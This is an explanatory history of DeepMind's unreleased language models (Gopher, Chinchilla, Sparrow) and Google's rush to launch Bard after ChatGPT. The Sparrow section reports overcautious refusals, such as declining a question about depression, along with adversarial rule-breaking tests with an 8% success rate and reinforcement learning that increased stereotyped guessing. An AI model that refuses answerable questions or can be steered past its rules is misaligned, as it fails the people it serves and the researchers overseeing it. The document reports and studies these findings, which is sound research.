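# Why DeepMind published language models without releasing them, and how Google came to rush out Bard (2020–2023)

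## What were DeepMind and Google Brain, and what counts as releasing a language model?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Google bought in 2014. Between late 2020 and 2022, its researchers trained several large language models, the kind of program that underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT, and described them in papers, but the public got no access to them. Google also had its own AI laboratory, Google Brain, mainly in California. Google's researchers built chatbots in these years too, and the company kept them almost entirely in-house. This changed after OpenAI, a much smaller company in San Francisco, opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, and in April it announced that it would merge DeepMind and Brain into Google DeepMind.

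### How a text predictor becomes a chatbot

A language model is a neural network, meaning a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The network takes the tokens so far and gives a probability for each token that could come next. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text X, with tokens x₁ to xₙ, as the product of these steps:

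P(X) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". To generate text, a program picks a likely next token, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on an enormous quantity of text, checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. Gopher, the DeepMind model that Rae and colleagues describe, had 280 billion parameters. DeepMind trained it on 300 billion tokens, about an eighth of a collection of 2.35 billion web pages, books, news articles and code documents. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. A laboratory with a fixed amount of computing can use it for more parameters or more text. DeepMind later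 concluded that Gopher had too many parameters and too little text for the amount of computing used to train it, and built Chinchilla, a smaller model that performed better.

A model at this stage only continues text, so it is not yet a chatbot. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer or by another question. Rae and colleagues acknowledge that training rewards a model for predicting everything in a text, including the parts nobody cares about. The easy remedy, which they tried with Gopher, is to begin with a prompt that describes a polite assistant and shows it in conversation, so that the most likely continuation is more of that conversation.

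Reinforcement learning from human feedback goes further by changing the parameters themselves. People look at several answers to the same question and mark the ones they prefer. Engineers use those judgments to train a second network to predict how highly a person would rate an answer. The language model then produces many answers, the second network scores them, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. This takes far less computing than the first stage but a lot of human labour. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby compared learning from data to reading every book in the Library of Congress, and reinforcement learning to finding out by trial and error how a glass of water behaves. With human feedback, people's ratings determine what counts as success.

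### From a paper to a product

Publishing a language model means describing it in a paper or blog post. Releasing it means letting people outside the company use it, even if only in a small test with invited users. The difference matters to outsiders because a paper tells them how the model was built and how it scored on the developer's own tests, but they need access to look for failures that the developer missed or left out. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, and lists DeepMind's Gopher among the examples at the closed end. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced Gopher on 8 December 2021, a year after it was trained. DeepMind named its own researchers as the intended users in the accompanying paper and ruled out making the model public.

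The next step up is to show a model to a few trusted outsiders or release it in stages. OpenAI did both with GPT-2, a model of 1.5 billion parameters. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI said it would hold back the full model because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released a much smaller version instead. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two largest with partners who worked on AI and security. In August it released a third size and warned that misuse or a partner's findings could still change its plans for the largest, which it released in November. OpenAI had described its approach as an experiment and had admitted from the start that other researchers could reproduce the model, so the delay would mainly gain time.

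OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a programming interface, or API. The model stays on the developer's computers, and customers' software sends it text and gets text back. OpenAI opened this service in June 2020 as a private test for approved applicants. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for preferring it to a download. The service would earn money for research, small firms could not afford to run so large a model themselves, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. Because an API served both commercial and safety aims, it is hard for outsiders to tell which decided the matter. OpenAI loosened its controls over time. It licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020 (OpenAI, 2020) and dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries in November 2021, three weeks before the Gopher paper appeared (OpenAI, 2021).

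A developer can also share the weights, the file of the model's parameters, but then it has little control over how the model is used. Solaiman's example of a downloadable model from a large company is Meta's OPT-175B, which researchers could request in 2022. The international group of more than a thousand researchers that built BLOOM also opened up its training data and development process.

ChatGPT was a public app. Solaiman ranks this kind of access as less open than an API, because users get a text box and can do only what the page allows. But an app reaches the most people, since it requires no programming. A company can therefore release a model to millions of people while revealing very little about it, or publish a detailed paper on a model that nobody outside the company will ever use.

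Among the prominent systems from 2018 to 2022 that Solaiman charted, Alphabet's DeepMind and Google had the most closed ones, while OpenAI most often restricted access without shutting it off. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open whoever made them. The survey covers only systems their makers had disclosed, so it probably understates how much the companies were keeping to themselves.

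*Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates one drawback of closed models. Its author tested research methods on LaMDA, Google's large chatbot model, while working at the company in 2022. Google has since retired the versions involved, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly.

### Who ran what in 2020

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in November 2010 to build general-purpose artificial intelligence. Much of what outsiders know about how the company worked internally comes from *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography of Hassabis based on more than thirty hours of conversation with him and on interviews with critics and rivals, including Suleyman, who was by then estranged from him. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Google paid £400 million for DeepMind at the start of 2014 and later spent nearly a billion dollars a year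 on its research. DeepMind became known for its work on games and science. Its AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in November 2020, the month Gopher's training began, its AlphaFold system predicted the shapes of many proteins with laboratory-level accuracy.

Google Brain started in 2011 and was based at Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Its researchers helped invent the Transformer, the 2017 network design that GPT-3, Gopher and ChatGPT all use. They also built Meena, a chatbot that Google described in 2020 and later developed into LaMDA. Brain and DeepMind had the same parent company but competed with each other. Mallaby writes that the two teams, eight time zones apart, did not like each other.

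DeepMind and Google Brain were formally in different companies. Alphabet, the holding company, owned both Google and DeepMind. Neowin's *The co-founder of DeepMind is joining Google to work on AI* (2019) noted that Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, had just become Alphabet's chief executive. Hassabis was chief executive of DeepMind and Legg its chief scientist, while Jeff Dean headed AI at Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google recruits DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman to join its AI team* (2019). Dean's responsibilities included Brain. Hassabis therefore had no authority over Brain, Dean had none over DeepMind, and Pichai was the only executive in charge of both.

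Other people ran Google's products. Google had separated search from AI in 2018, when Ben Gomes took over search and Dean took over AI, Search Engine Land reported. Prabhakar Raghavan, who had run the advertising business, replaced Gomes in June 2020, and Thomas Kurian ran the cloud division, which sells computing to other firms. DeepMind had no search engine, voice assistant or cloud service, so it needed a division it did not control to put a model in front of Google's users. It had also just lost Suleyman, the founder who had led its applied work, to a policy job at Google, and its leaders were trying to win more independence from the parent company.

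OpenAI was the obvious rival. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they did not want Google to control the technology. By 2020, Altman was running it and it had added a for-profit arm. The GPT-3 interface was its first commercial product (Vanian, 2020, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*). OpenAI said openly that it needed products to help pay for its research, whereas DeepMind had Google's money. Mallaby thinks DeepMind believed it was well ahead of OpenAI and did not really worry about it until ChatGPT.

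The research arrangements of all three Alphabet leaders have changed since 2020. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) reported in August 2026 that Hassabis was becoming Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who co-wrote the Gopher paper, was taking over daily operations under Pichai, and that Dean was leaving to start a company.

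### The sequence of events, and the puzzle

The table gives the main dates, with the access that people outside each company had at the time.

| Date | Event | Outside access |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2020 | DeepMind trains Gopher | None |
| May 2021 | Google announces LaMDA | None |
| November 2021 | OpenAI drops the GPT-3 waiting list | Developers in supported countries |
| 8 December 2021 | DeepMind publishes Gopher | None |
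| March 2022 | DeepMind publishes Chinchilla | None |
| April 2022 | Google announces PaLM, with 540 billion parameters | None |
| August 2022 | Google opens AI Test Kitchen, an app with restricted LaMDA demonstrations | Small groups who register |
| September 2022 | DeepMind publishes Sparrow, a dialogue agent built on Chinchilla | None |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | General public |
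| December 2022 | Google begins its "code red", an emergency response to ChatGPT | Not applicable |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard | Trusted testers |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard, running on LaMDA | Users in the US and UK, from a waiting list |
| 20 April 2023 | Pichai announces the merger of Brain and DeepMind | Not applicable |

DeepMind finished training Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, nearly two years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. DeepMind also had Google's computers and money behind it. OpenAI had a smaller model, less computing power and less money, but it reached the public first. Google, after holding back for years, then released its own public chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT's launch.

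Participants and observers have offered several explanations for why DeepMind didn't release its language models. One is that its researchers and managers took the risks seriously and thought it wrong to release them. Another is that the models weren't good enough, because they made things up, could be offensive and cost a lot to run. A third is that Google risked harming its reputation for reliable answers and its search business, which earned its money from advertisements beside lists of links. DeepMind may also never have been aiming for a chatbot, given its interest in games, science and general intelligence. Or its leaders may have wanted to launch one but lacked the authority.

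Several of these explanations could be true together, and they may apply differently to DeepMind and to Google, but they predict different evidence. If the models were not ready, there should be records of specific faults that engineers fixed before launch. If a safety policy prevented release, the companies should have kept to it at least partly after a competitor moved first. If the reason was fear for the search business, that fear would have become a reason to launch as soon as someone else's chatbot threatened search. If DeepMind lacked the authority to release models, people there should have asked to release something and been refused.

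## What did DeepMind publish about Gopher and Chinchilla, and what did it keep back?

Gopher was the largest of six language models that DeepMind built to find out how much models improve with size. The smallest had 44 million parameters, and DeepMind trained all six on the same amount of text from the same collection.

### Gopher's training and test scores

Rae and colleagues report that 48% of Gopher's training text came from web pages DeepMind had gathered and filtered itself, and 27% came from books. News articles and C4, an existing collection of web text, supplied 10% each, and the rest was computer code and Wikipedia. Nearly all of the text was in English. The researchers removed duplicates and low-quality pages, and they trained smaller models on the web text at each stage of cleaning to check that the cleaning helped. Training Gopher took 920 hours, or about 38 days, in November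 and December 2020, on 4,096 of Google's own AI chips in a data centre in Georgia.

The team tested Gopher on 152 tasks, which ranged from school exams to checking facts and spotting irony. Most were multiple choice. Gopher didn't have to write anything for these, because the software compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers and counted the most probable one as its choice. A high score shows that a model has absorbed a lot of knowledge, but the tests mostly didn't measure how well it writes long answers to strangers' questions, which a chatbot also has to do.

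Published results from earlier language models were available for 124 of the tasks, and Gopher beat the best of them on 100, or 81%. The earlier models included GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters. One of the tests was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, where random guessing scores 25%. Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%, while the estimate for human experts was 89.8%. In September 2021, forecasters competing for prizes expected AI to reach Gopher's level between June 2022 and June 2023, although Gopher had already existed for nine months.

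Size helped much less with mathematics, logic and common sense. Gopher got 23.7% of MMLU's high-school mathematics questions right, slightly worse than guessing. Compared with the best of its five smaller versions, it improved by more than a quarter on 79 of the 152 tasks but made no gain on 16. Rae and colleagues thought size alone was unlikely to lead to breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

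The researchers also tried Gopher as a chatbot, with a prompt describing a polite assistant. In one published conversation it discussed cell biology quite well and gave a working Wikipedia address, but made a mistake about single-celled organisms. In another it named the wrong winner of the 2021 women's US Open in tennis, said that South America had no French-speaking countries and then denied doubting its answers. They next further trained a version of Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue and asked people to compare its replies with those of the version that only had the prompt. Across 1,400 ratings, people preferred each version half the time.

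By late 2021 DeepMind had a chatbot that worked some of the time, but its researchers warned that it was not consistently reliable or factual. That is some evidence that the models weren't ready. But OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, which did much worse than Gopher on MMLU, so faults like these did not rule out a limited release.

### The year before publication

Rae and colleagues didn't explain in their paper why a year passed between Gopher's training and its publication, and DeepMind didn't mention the delay in its announcement.

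Research took up at least part of the year. Besides running the 152 tasks, the team measured bias and offensive language, experimented with dialogue and looked for ways to make large models more efficient. Some of this work must have continued into the autumn, since the paper includes the September 2021 forecast and corrects Gopher's tennis answer to Emma Raducanu, who won that month. A shortage of computing is unlikely to have caused the delay, because by the paper's count all the tests on Gopher together used less than 1% as much computing as its training.

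DeepMind may also have delayed Gopher by some months to present it with other work, though nobody there gave that as the reason. Rae and colleagues announced it alongside a paper on the risks of language models and another on RETRO, a design that looks up relevant passages in a huge database while it predicts text. RETRO needed about a tenth of the parameters of ordinary models to get comparable results.

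DeepMind does not seem to have been in a hurry. It could have announced the main scores early in 2021 and published the full analysis later. Mallaby's view that DeepMind felt well ahead of OpenAI would help explain why it waited, as would its researchers' doubts about how far language models could go. Oriol Vinyals, who worked on Gopher, told Fortune (2021) that language was one part of a "broader portfolio of approaches" to intelligence. For most of 2021, outsiders judged the state of the field by GPT-3 and its imitators, without knowing that DeepMind had a better model.

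### How should a laboratory spend a fixed amount of computing?

A laboratory usually knows in advance how many chips it can use and for how long, and it has the resources to train its largest model only once. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) looked for the best balance between parameters and training text for a given amount of computing, and built Chinchilla to test their answer.

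A simple approximation gives the cost of training:

computing ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic. For each token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four. For DeepMind's two models this gives:

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations
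- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

By this approximation, Chinchilla took about 17% more compute to train than Gopher, but Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal. Their main text gives Gopher's as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, a figure they attribute to Rae and colleagues. Their own slightly more accurate count, in an appendix, is 6.3 × 10²³. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on nearly five times as much text, using about the same compute.

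Most laboratories had been using extra computing power to make their models larger. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had advised laboratories with ten times as much computing power to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing, three times the size of GPT-3, was trained on 270 billion.

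Hoffmann and colleagues found a flaw in how the OpenAI researchers had reached this advice. Training software adjusts a model in steps that shrink on a schedule, and the model does best if the schedule ends when the training text runs out. The OpenAI team had used one schedule for all its models and taken measurements partway through. This made short training runs look less effective than they could be, which skewed the results in favour of larger models. Many of the team's models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

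DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and analysed them in three ways. All three use each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token.

In the first method, the researchers trained models of many sizes, each on four different amounts of text. For each compute budget, they found the model with the lowest loss. They then fitted a curve through these results to see how the best model size and amount of text grew with the budget.

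For the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each, giving every model as much text as the budget allowed. For each budget, plotting loss against model size produced a U-shaped curve. Loss was higher for the smallest models, which couldn't learn enough, and for the largest, which used up the budget after too little text. The lowest point on the curve gave the best size, and the researchers tracked how that size changed as the budget increased.

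The third method was to fit an equation to all the results, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little text. For Gopher, these penalties are about 0.05 and 0.25, so making it infinitely large would have lowered its loss by only about 0.05. Chinchilla is smaller but was trained on more text, so its penalties are about 0.08 and 0.16. Its total loss is 1.94, against 1.99 for Gopher.

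The next table shows how the best size and the best amount of text grow with computing, C, according to each method.

| Method | Best number of parameters grows as | Best number of tokens grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss along training runs | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Valleys at fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted equation | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| OpenAI's advice of 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

With an exponent of 0.5 for both, a laboratory with 100 times as much computing power should use ten times the parameters and ten times the text. By OpenAI's figures, it should use about 29 times the parameters and only three and a half times the text. DeepMind would have needed about 17 times as much computing power and around six trillion tokens for Gopher's size to be the right choice.

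### Was Chinchilla better?

The three methods put the best size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose 70 billion, partly because a smaller model would have needed even more training text.

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0% and the 63.4% that the forecasters had expected for June 2023, more than a year later. It beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 BIG-bench tasks, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on tests of how well the models predicted text, because Chinchilla had been trained on much more text than Gopher and was more likely to have seen the test passages already.

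Hoffmann and colleagues also cast doubt on one of Gopher's most striking results. Gopher had scored 71.6% on a high-school reading exam, compared with 47.9% for Megatron-Turing. They pointed out that the two models' developers had formatted the questions differently, so the scores were not comparable.

The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher isn't perfect either. For Chinchilla, DeepMind had also improved the software that adjusts the parameters and stored some numbers more precisely, and its tests on small models showed that these changes helped. Some of Chinchilla's lead may therefore come from them rather than from the balance between model size and amount of training text. DeepMind also had only two large models to compare, with nothing in between. Still, the three methods had predicted the outcome from much smaller models, and repeating the second method on two other sets of text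 gave similar results.

Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, soon did better than Chinchilla on a range of tasks. In *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, a DeepMind blog post from April 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues noted that PaLM had taken about five times as much computing to train. They estimated that the best model for that budget would have had 140 billion parameters, about a quarter of PaLM's size, and trained on 3 trillion tokens.

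### The cost of answering a question

A developer pays once to train a model but pays to run it every time someone uses it. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Gopher needs roughly 560 billion operations per token and Chinchilla 140 billion.

Chinchilla also needs less hardware. DeepMind stored each of Gopher's parameters in two bytes, for a total of 560 gigabytes, while Chinchilla would take 140 gigabytes in the same format. Each core of the chips that trained Gopher had about 17 gigabytes of memory, so holding the parameters alone would take at least 33 cores for Gopher and nine for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues mentioned these savings and said that a smaller model is also faster to query.

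This weakens the explanation that DeepMind released nothing because its models cost too much to run. Gopher was expensive to run, but Chinchilla had less than half as many parameters as GPT-3, which OpenAI was already running for paying customers. Cost could still have put DeepMind off offering a free service to millions of people, but it doesn't explain why DeepMind gave no access even to a small group of invited researchers.

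Developers have since trained models on well over Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the ratio suggests, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). The extra training makes sense for a model that many people will use, because it improves the answers without increasing the compute needed to produce them.

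### What outsiders received

The table lists what DeepMind shared about the two models when it published them.

| Item | Shared? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Yes | Design, training settings and sources of text; for Chinchilla, also the three scaling methods and their results |
| Results | Yes | Scores on each task, tests for bias and offensive language, and selected conversations with Gopher |
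| Model cards | Yes | Standard summaries of each model's intended uses, tests and known faults |
| Training text | No | Description and statistics only |
| Software for cleaning the text | No | Description of the steps only |
| Weights | No | None for any size of model |
| Programming interface | No | No access for customers or outside researchers |
| Public demonstration | No | Printed conversations with Gopher only |

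Chinchilla's model card repeats the restrictions in Gopher's, including the sentence "We will not make this model available publicly." Both cards also warn against building applications on the models without further work on safety and fairness. These restrictions left open the possibility of using the models in products later. Rae and colleagues at least considered it, since they wrote that DeepMind would share responsibility for safeguards wherever anyone deployed Gopher.

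Outsiders could not question Gopher themselves or check whether the published conversations were typical. Rae and colleagues said that both successes and failures were common, but gave no rate for either.

DeepMind was much more open about its methods. Any competitor could learn from the Chinchilla result how to get a better model for the same money, so someone worried about a race between laboratories might have preferred DeepMind to keep it quiet. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS later gave Hoffmann and colleagues an Outstanding Paper award for the work. A company mainly interested in protecting a commercial lead would more likely have kept the recipe secret and sold access to the model, as OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 while withholding its weights. DeepMind seems to have acted more like a research laboratory that wanted credit for its findings and either feared how strangers might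 use the model or had no product to put it in.

Other developers soon used the recipe. The chip company Cerebras trained a family of models on the Pile, a public collection of text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that this ratio was close to the best for that data too. But to compare their results with DeepMind's, the Cerebras researchers had to estimate the losses of DeepMind's models from a chart in the Chinchilla paper.

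## How close was Sparrow to being a product?

The simplest explanation for DeepMind's restraint is that it had nothing fit to release. Sparrow is the best test of this, because DeepMind designed it as a chatbot from the start and announced it on 22 September 2022, ten weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) explains how DeepMind built Sparrow and gives many examples of its failures.

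### How Sparrow worked

The team started with Chinchilla and gave it a prompt, based on Gopher's, that showed the assistant declining requests such as one for medical advice. They also used this prompted Chinchilla as the baseline for judging whether further training helped.

The researchers then wrote 23 rules. Most forbade things like making threats, using stereotypes, claiming to have a body or giving legal advice. A few were about being helpful, such as staying on topic. The researchers based the rules mainly on published work about harmful language, and a company lawyer helped with the ones on medical, legal and financial advice.

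Paid participants judged the chatbot's replies in two tasks. In one, they read an unfinished conversation with several possible replies and picked the best. DeepMind collected about 50,000 of these comparisons and reused another 23,000 from GopherCite, an earlier system that answered single questions with quotations from the web. In the other, each participant received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it and then judged whether it had. This produced 14,576 conversations.

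Giving people one rule at a time had practical advantages. Participants who were asked to look for harm in general rarely tried to get financial advice, even though their instructions listed it. Raters also agreed more often about specific rules than about whether a conversation was harmful overall.

DeepMind used the judgments to train two further models. The preference model, which scores replies, is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The rule model reads a conversation and one rule, and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed it. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow wrote replies and the software rewarded each one as follows:

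reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

The practice conversations came from a set of questions, the participants, and hostile questions that Chinchilla generated. Sparrow also continued conversations by playing both the user and the assistant.

Sparrow could also search the web. It wrote a Google query, and the software took a passage of up to 500 characters from one of the results and added it to the conversation. Sparrow then wrote its answer, and the user saw the answer with the passage and the name of the web page underneath.

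The full system prepared eight replies each time. It wrote four without searching and four from different search results, and showed the user only the one with the highest score:

score = eᵖ / (eᵖ + eᵐ) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the reply's preference score, m is the average preference score, and each r is the probability that the reply obeys one of the n rules. The first part is 0.5 for an average reply and approaches 1 for a very appealing one. The second part is a kind of average of the rule probabilities. If a reply is certain to obey 22 rules but has only a 1% chance of obeying the last, it loses just 18% of its score. An appealing reply could therefore win even when the rule model was almost sure that it broke a rule.

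### How often it was right, and how often it broke the rules

DeepMind's headline result was that 78% of Sparrow's factual answers were plausible and supported by the evidence shown. The prompted model scored 61% when it had to search every time, and 71% when it could choose the best of eight replies. So much of the improvement came from choosing among several replies rather than the new training.

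The 78% covers only answers that came with evidence. Sparrow gave evidence in 84% of the cases where raters thought it was needed, so about 66% of all factual questions got an answer with evidence that supported it. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the blog post announcing Sparrow, leaves out this distinction. In some of the remaining cases, Sparrow was right not to cite anything, such as when it declined to give medical advice.

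Sparrow's answers could also match their evidence and still be wrong. It said that *A Midsummer Night's Dream* was Shakespeare's most performed play, with 118 stagings, but the figure on the web page came from a sample of 1,000 productions. In another conversation, it misread a sport's rating of 7.88 as a time and insisted that many people had swum 100 metres in 7.88 seconds.

In a small test, some of the researchers who built Sparrow checked the facts in 200 ordinary conversations. They rated 82% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, compared with 63% for the prompted model without search. They also warned that anyone looking for false answers could easily find them.

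Participants tested 18 of Sparrow's rules by trying to make it break one, and succeeded in 8% of conversations. DeepMind said the prompted model broke rules roughly three times as often. But the training did not help with the rules on stereotypes, subtle prejudice, insults, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected that search was part of the problem, because Sparrow could usually find a convincing web page containing medical advice or a stereotype. They had also collected less data on some of these rules to protect participants from upsetting material.

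An 8% failure rate is good for a research system under attack, but it would cause a lot of trouble at the scale of a public chatbot. If a million people used Sparrow and one in a hundred tried once to make it break a rule, about 800 would succeed. The rules also had gaps. When participants looked for harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained problems that none of the specific rules covered.

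### Why better manners did not remove bias

Sparrow could obey the rule against stereotypes in every reply and still be biased overall, for example by rarely mentioning women when people asked about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues looked for this with questions that each have one answer that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. A model scores 1 if it always gives the stereotyped answer, −1 if it never does, and 0 if it gives both equally often.

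Reinforcement learning made the bias worse. On a test of whether "he" or "she" refers to a person in a particular job, the bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. On another test, the right answer was "I don't know" because the questions didn't contain enough information. The average bias score there rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in ten of the eleven categories, which included age and disability. The main reason was that the trained model answered "I don't know" less often. Its accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 65%, and its wrong answers tended to follow the stereotype.

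These scores are small on a scale that runs to 1, but they were awkward for DeepMind because the training that made Sparrow more helpful and better at following rules had also made it guess more. Checking replies one by one would not have revealed the pattern.

Glaese and colleagues listed several other limits:

- Sparrow used only one short passage of evidence at a time, often copied its wording and had no check on whether the web page was trustworthy.
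- It could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, including its instructions, the conversation and the evidence.
- All the participants were native English speakers in the UK with university degrees, and they often disagreed about which reply was best.
- The rules were a test set that would "require substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage".

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who helped supervise the project, told VentureBeat that DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow because "we think that it has a lot of biases and flaws of other ...". Asked whether it would end up in a general assistant like Alexa or in more specialised products, he said they were "not close to there".

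### How did it compare with ChatGPT?

ChatGPT had many of Sparrow's faults. OpenAI (2022) warned in its launch post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote convincing nonsense, showed bias and obeyed harmful instructions. The table compares the two systems as their developers described them.

| | Sparrow, September 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters | A GPT-3.5 model of undisclosed size |
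| Human contribution | Comparing replies and trying to get rules broken | Writing model conversations and ranking replies |
| Main purpose | Answering factual questions and follow-ups | Following instructions of many kinds |
| Length of answers | Training penalised every extra token | Often too long, by OpenAI's own account |
| Web search | Yes, with a quoted passage and its source | None described |
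| Refusals | Learned from written rules | Learned in training, plus a separate content filter |
| Who could use it | Paid research participants | The public, free of charge |

DeepMind trained Sparrow in a similar way to ChatGPT, first on good example conversations and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Jacob Menick and Igor Babuschkin, who co-wrote the Gopher paper, appear in ChatGPT's acknowledgments, and Menick had also led the work on GopherCite. DeepMind had the basic technique behind ChatGPT, and Sparrow could also search the web, which ChatGPT could not.

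The bigger difference between Sparrow and ChatGPT was in what people could do with them. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on new conversations mixed with data from InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow written instructions, and one of its launch examples showed ChatGPT helping to fix code. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article from the following week, describes ChatGPT as able to write in many styles for many purposes. DeepMind tested Sparrow mostly on factual questions. Sparrow may have been able to write a decent poem or cover letter, since it was built on Chinchilla, which had learned from a wide range of text, but DeepMind published no tests of this and outsiders couldn't try it.

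DeepMind deliberately kept Sparrow's answers short, usually a few sentences. OpenAI said ChatGPT was wordy partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Short answers suit someone who wants a fact, but they probably made Sparrow less impressive to people who wanted an essay or a detailed explanation.

Sparrow's refusals could be clumsy too. When a user who had felt sad for weeks asked if this was depression, Sparrow replied that it wasn't a doctor, and added that its training had taught it to have no political, social or religious opinions. When the user asked for the symptoms of depression instead, Sparrow listed them. OpenAI had a similar problem, and said that training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could have answered correctly. Neither company published results that would show which chatbot refused too much or which was safer,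 and OpenAI's launch post has no equivalent of Sparrow's 8%.

The cost of running them is also uncertain. Writing eight replies with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.1 trillion operations for each token the user sees, not counting the searches and the scoring. If ChatGPT was as large as GPT-3, which is only a guess, it needed about 350 billion operations per token. The full version of Sparrow would then have needed around three times as much computation per token, though its answers were shorter. DeepMind could have reduced this by having Sparrow write only two replies, but in its tests that lowered the share of supported answers from 78% to 68%.

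DeepMind already had an interface that let participants chat with Sparrow and see its evidence. A public service would have needed accounts, monitoring and far more computing power, but a test with a few hundred researchers would have needed much less.

### What became of the private beta?

In January 2023, Demis Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind was considering releasing Sparrow to invited users in a "private beta" later that year. TIME reported that DeepMind was taking time to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. Hassabis thought it was right to be cautious.

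This is a slightly odd reason, because the version of Sparrow that DeepMind described in September already quoted its sources. The remaining work was presumably to make the citations more reliable, which would fit the earlier test results. The list of obstacles was also much shorter than the one Irving had given four months before. Either the team had made a lot of progress, or ChatGPT's success had made DeepMind more willing to test an imperfect system. No published evaluation of a later Sparrow shows which.

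For a while, the plan seemed to be moving ahead. In February, Fulterer (2023), in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, reported that DeepMind was working on a competitor to ChatGPT. In March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported that Sparrow was still due for a wider release that year and that DeepMind was developing Sparrow's ability to cite references. Hassabis told Axios that chatbots of this kind were useful but still "somewhat toy demonstrations".

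The beta does not appear to have happened. Google opened Bard that month, using LaMDA rather than Sparrow, and announced DeepMind's merger with Brain in April. When TIME interviewed Hassabis again later in 2023, the combined laboratory was building a new model called Gemini. *Book Review*, a 2026 article about Mallaby's biography, groups Sparrow and Bard as early responses to ChatGPT that were "shelved or off-target". Since Bard launched, Sparrow must be the one Google shelved.

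### How much does unreadiness explain?

Sparrow not being ready is a good explanation for why DeepMind did not offer it to the general public in September 2022. DeepMind's researchers had documented specific faults, and they said the system wasn't ready before ChatGPT came out, when they had less reason to make excuses. The explanation is even stronger for the prompted version of Gopher, which had no web search and none of Sparrow's training on rules.

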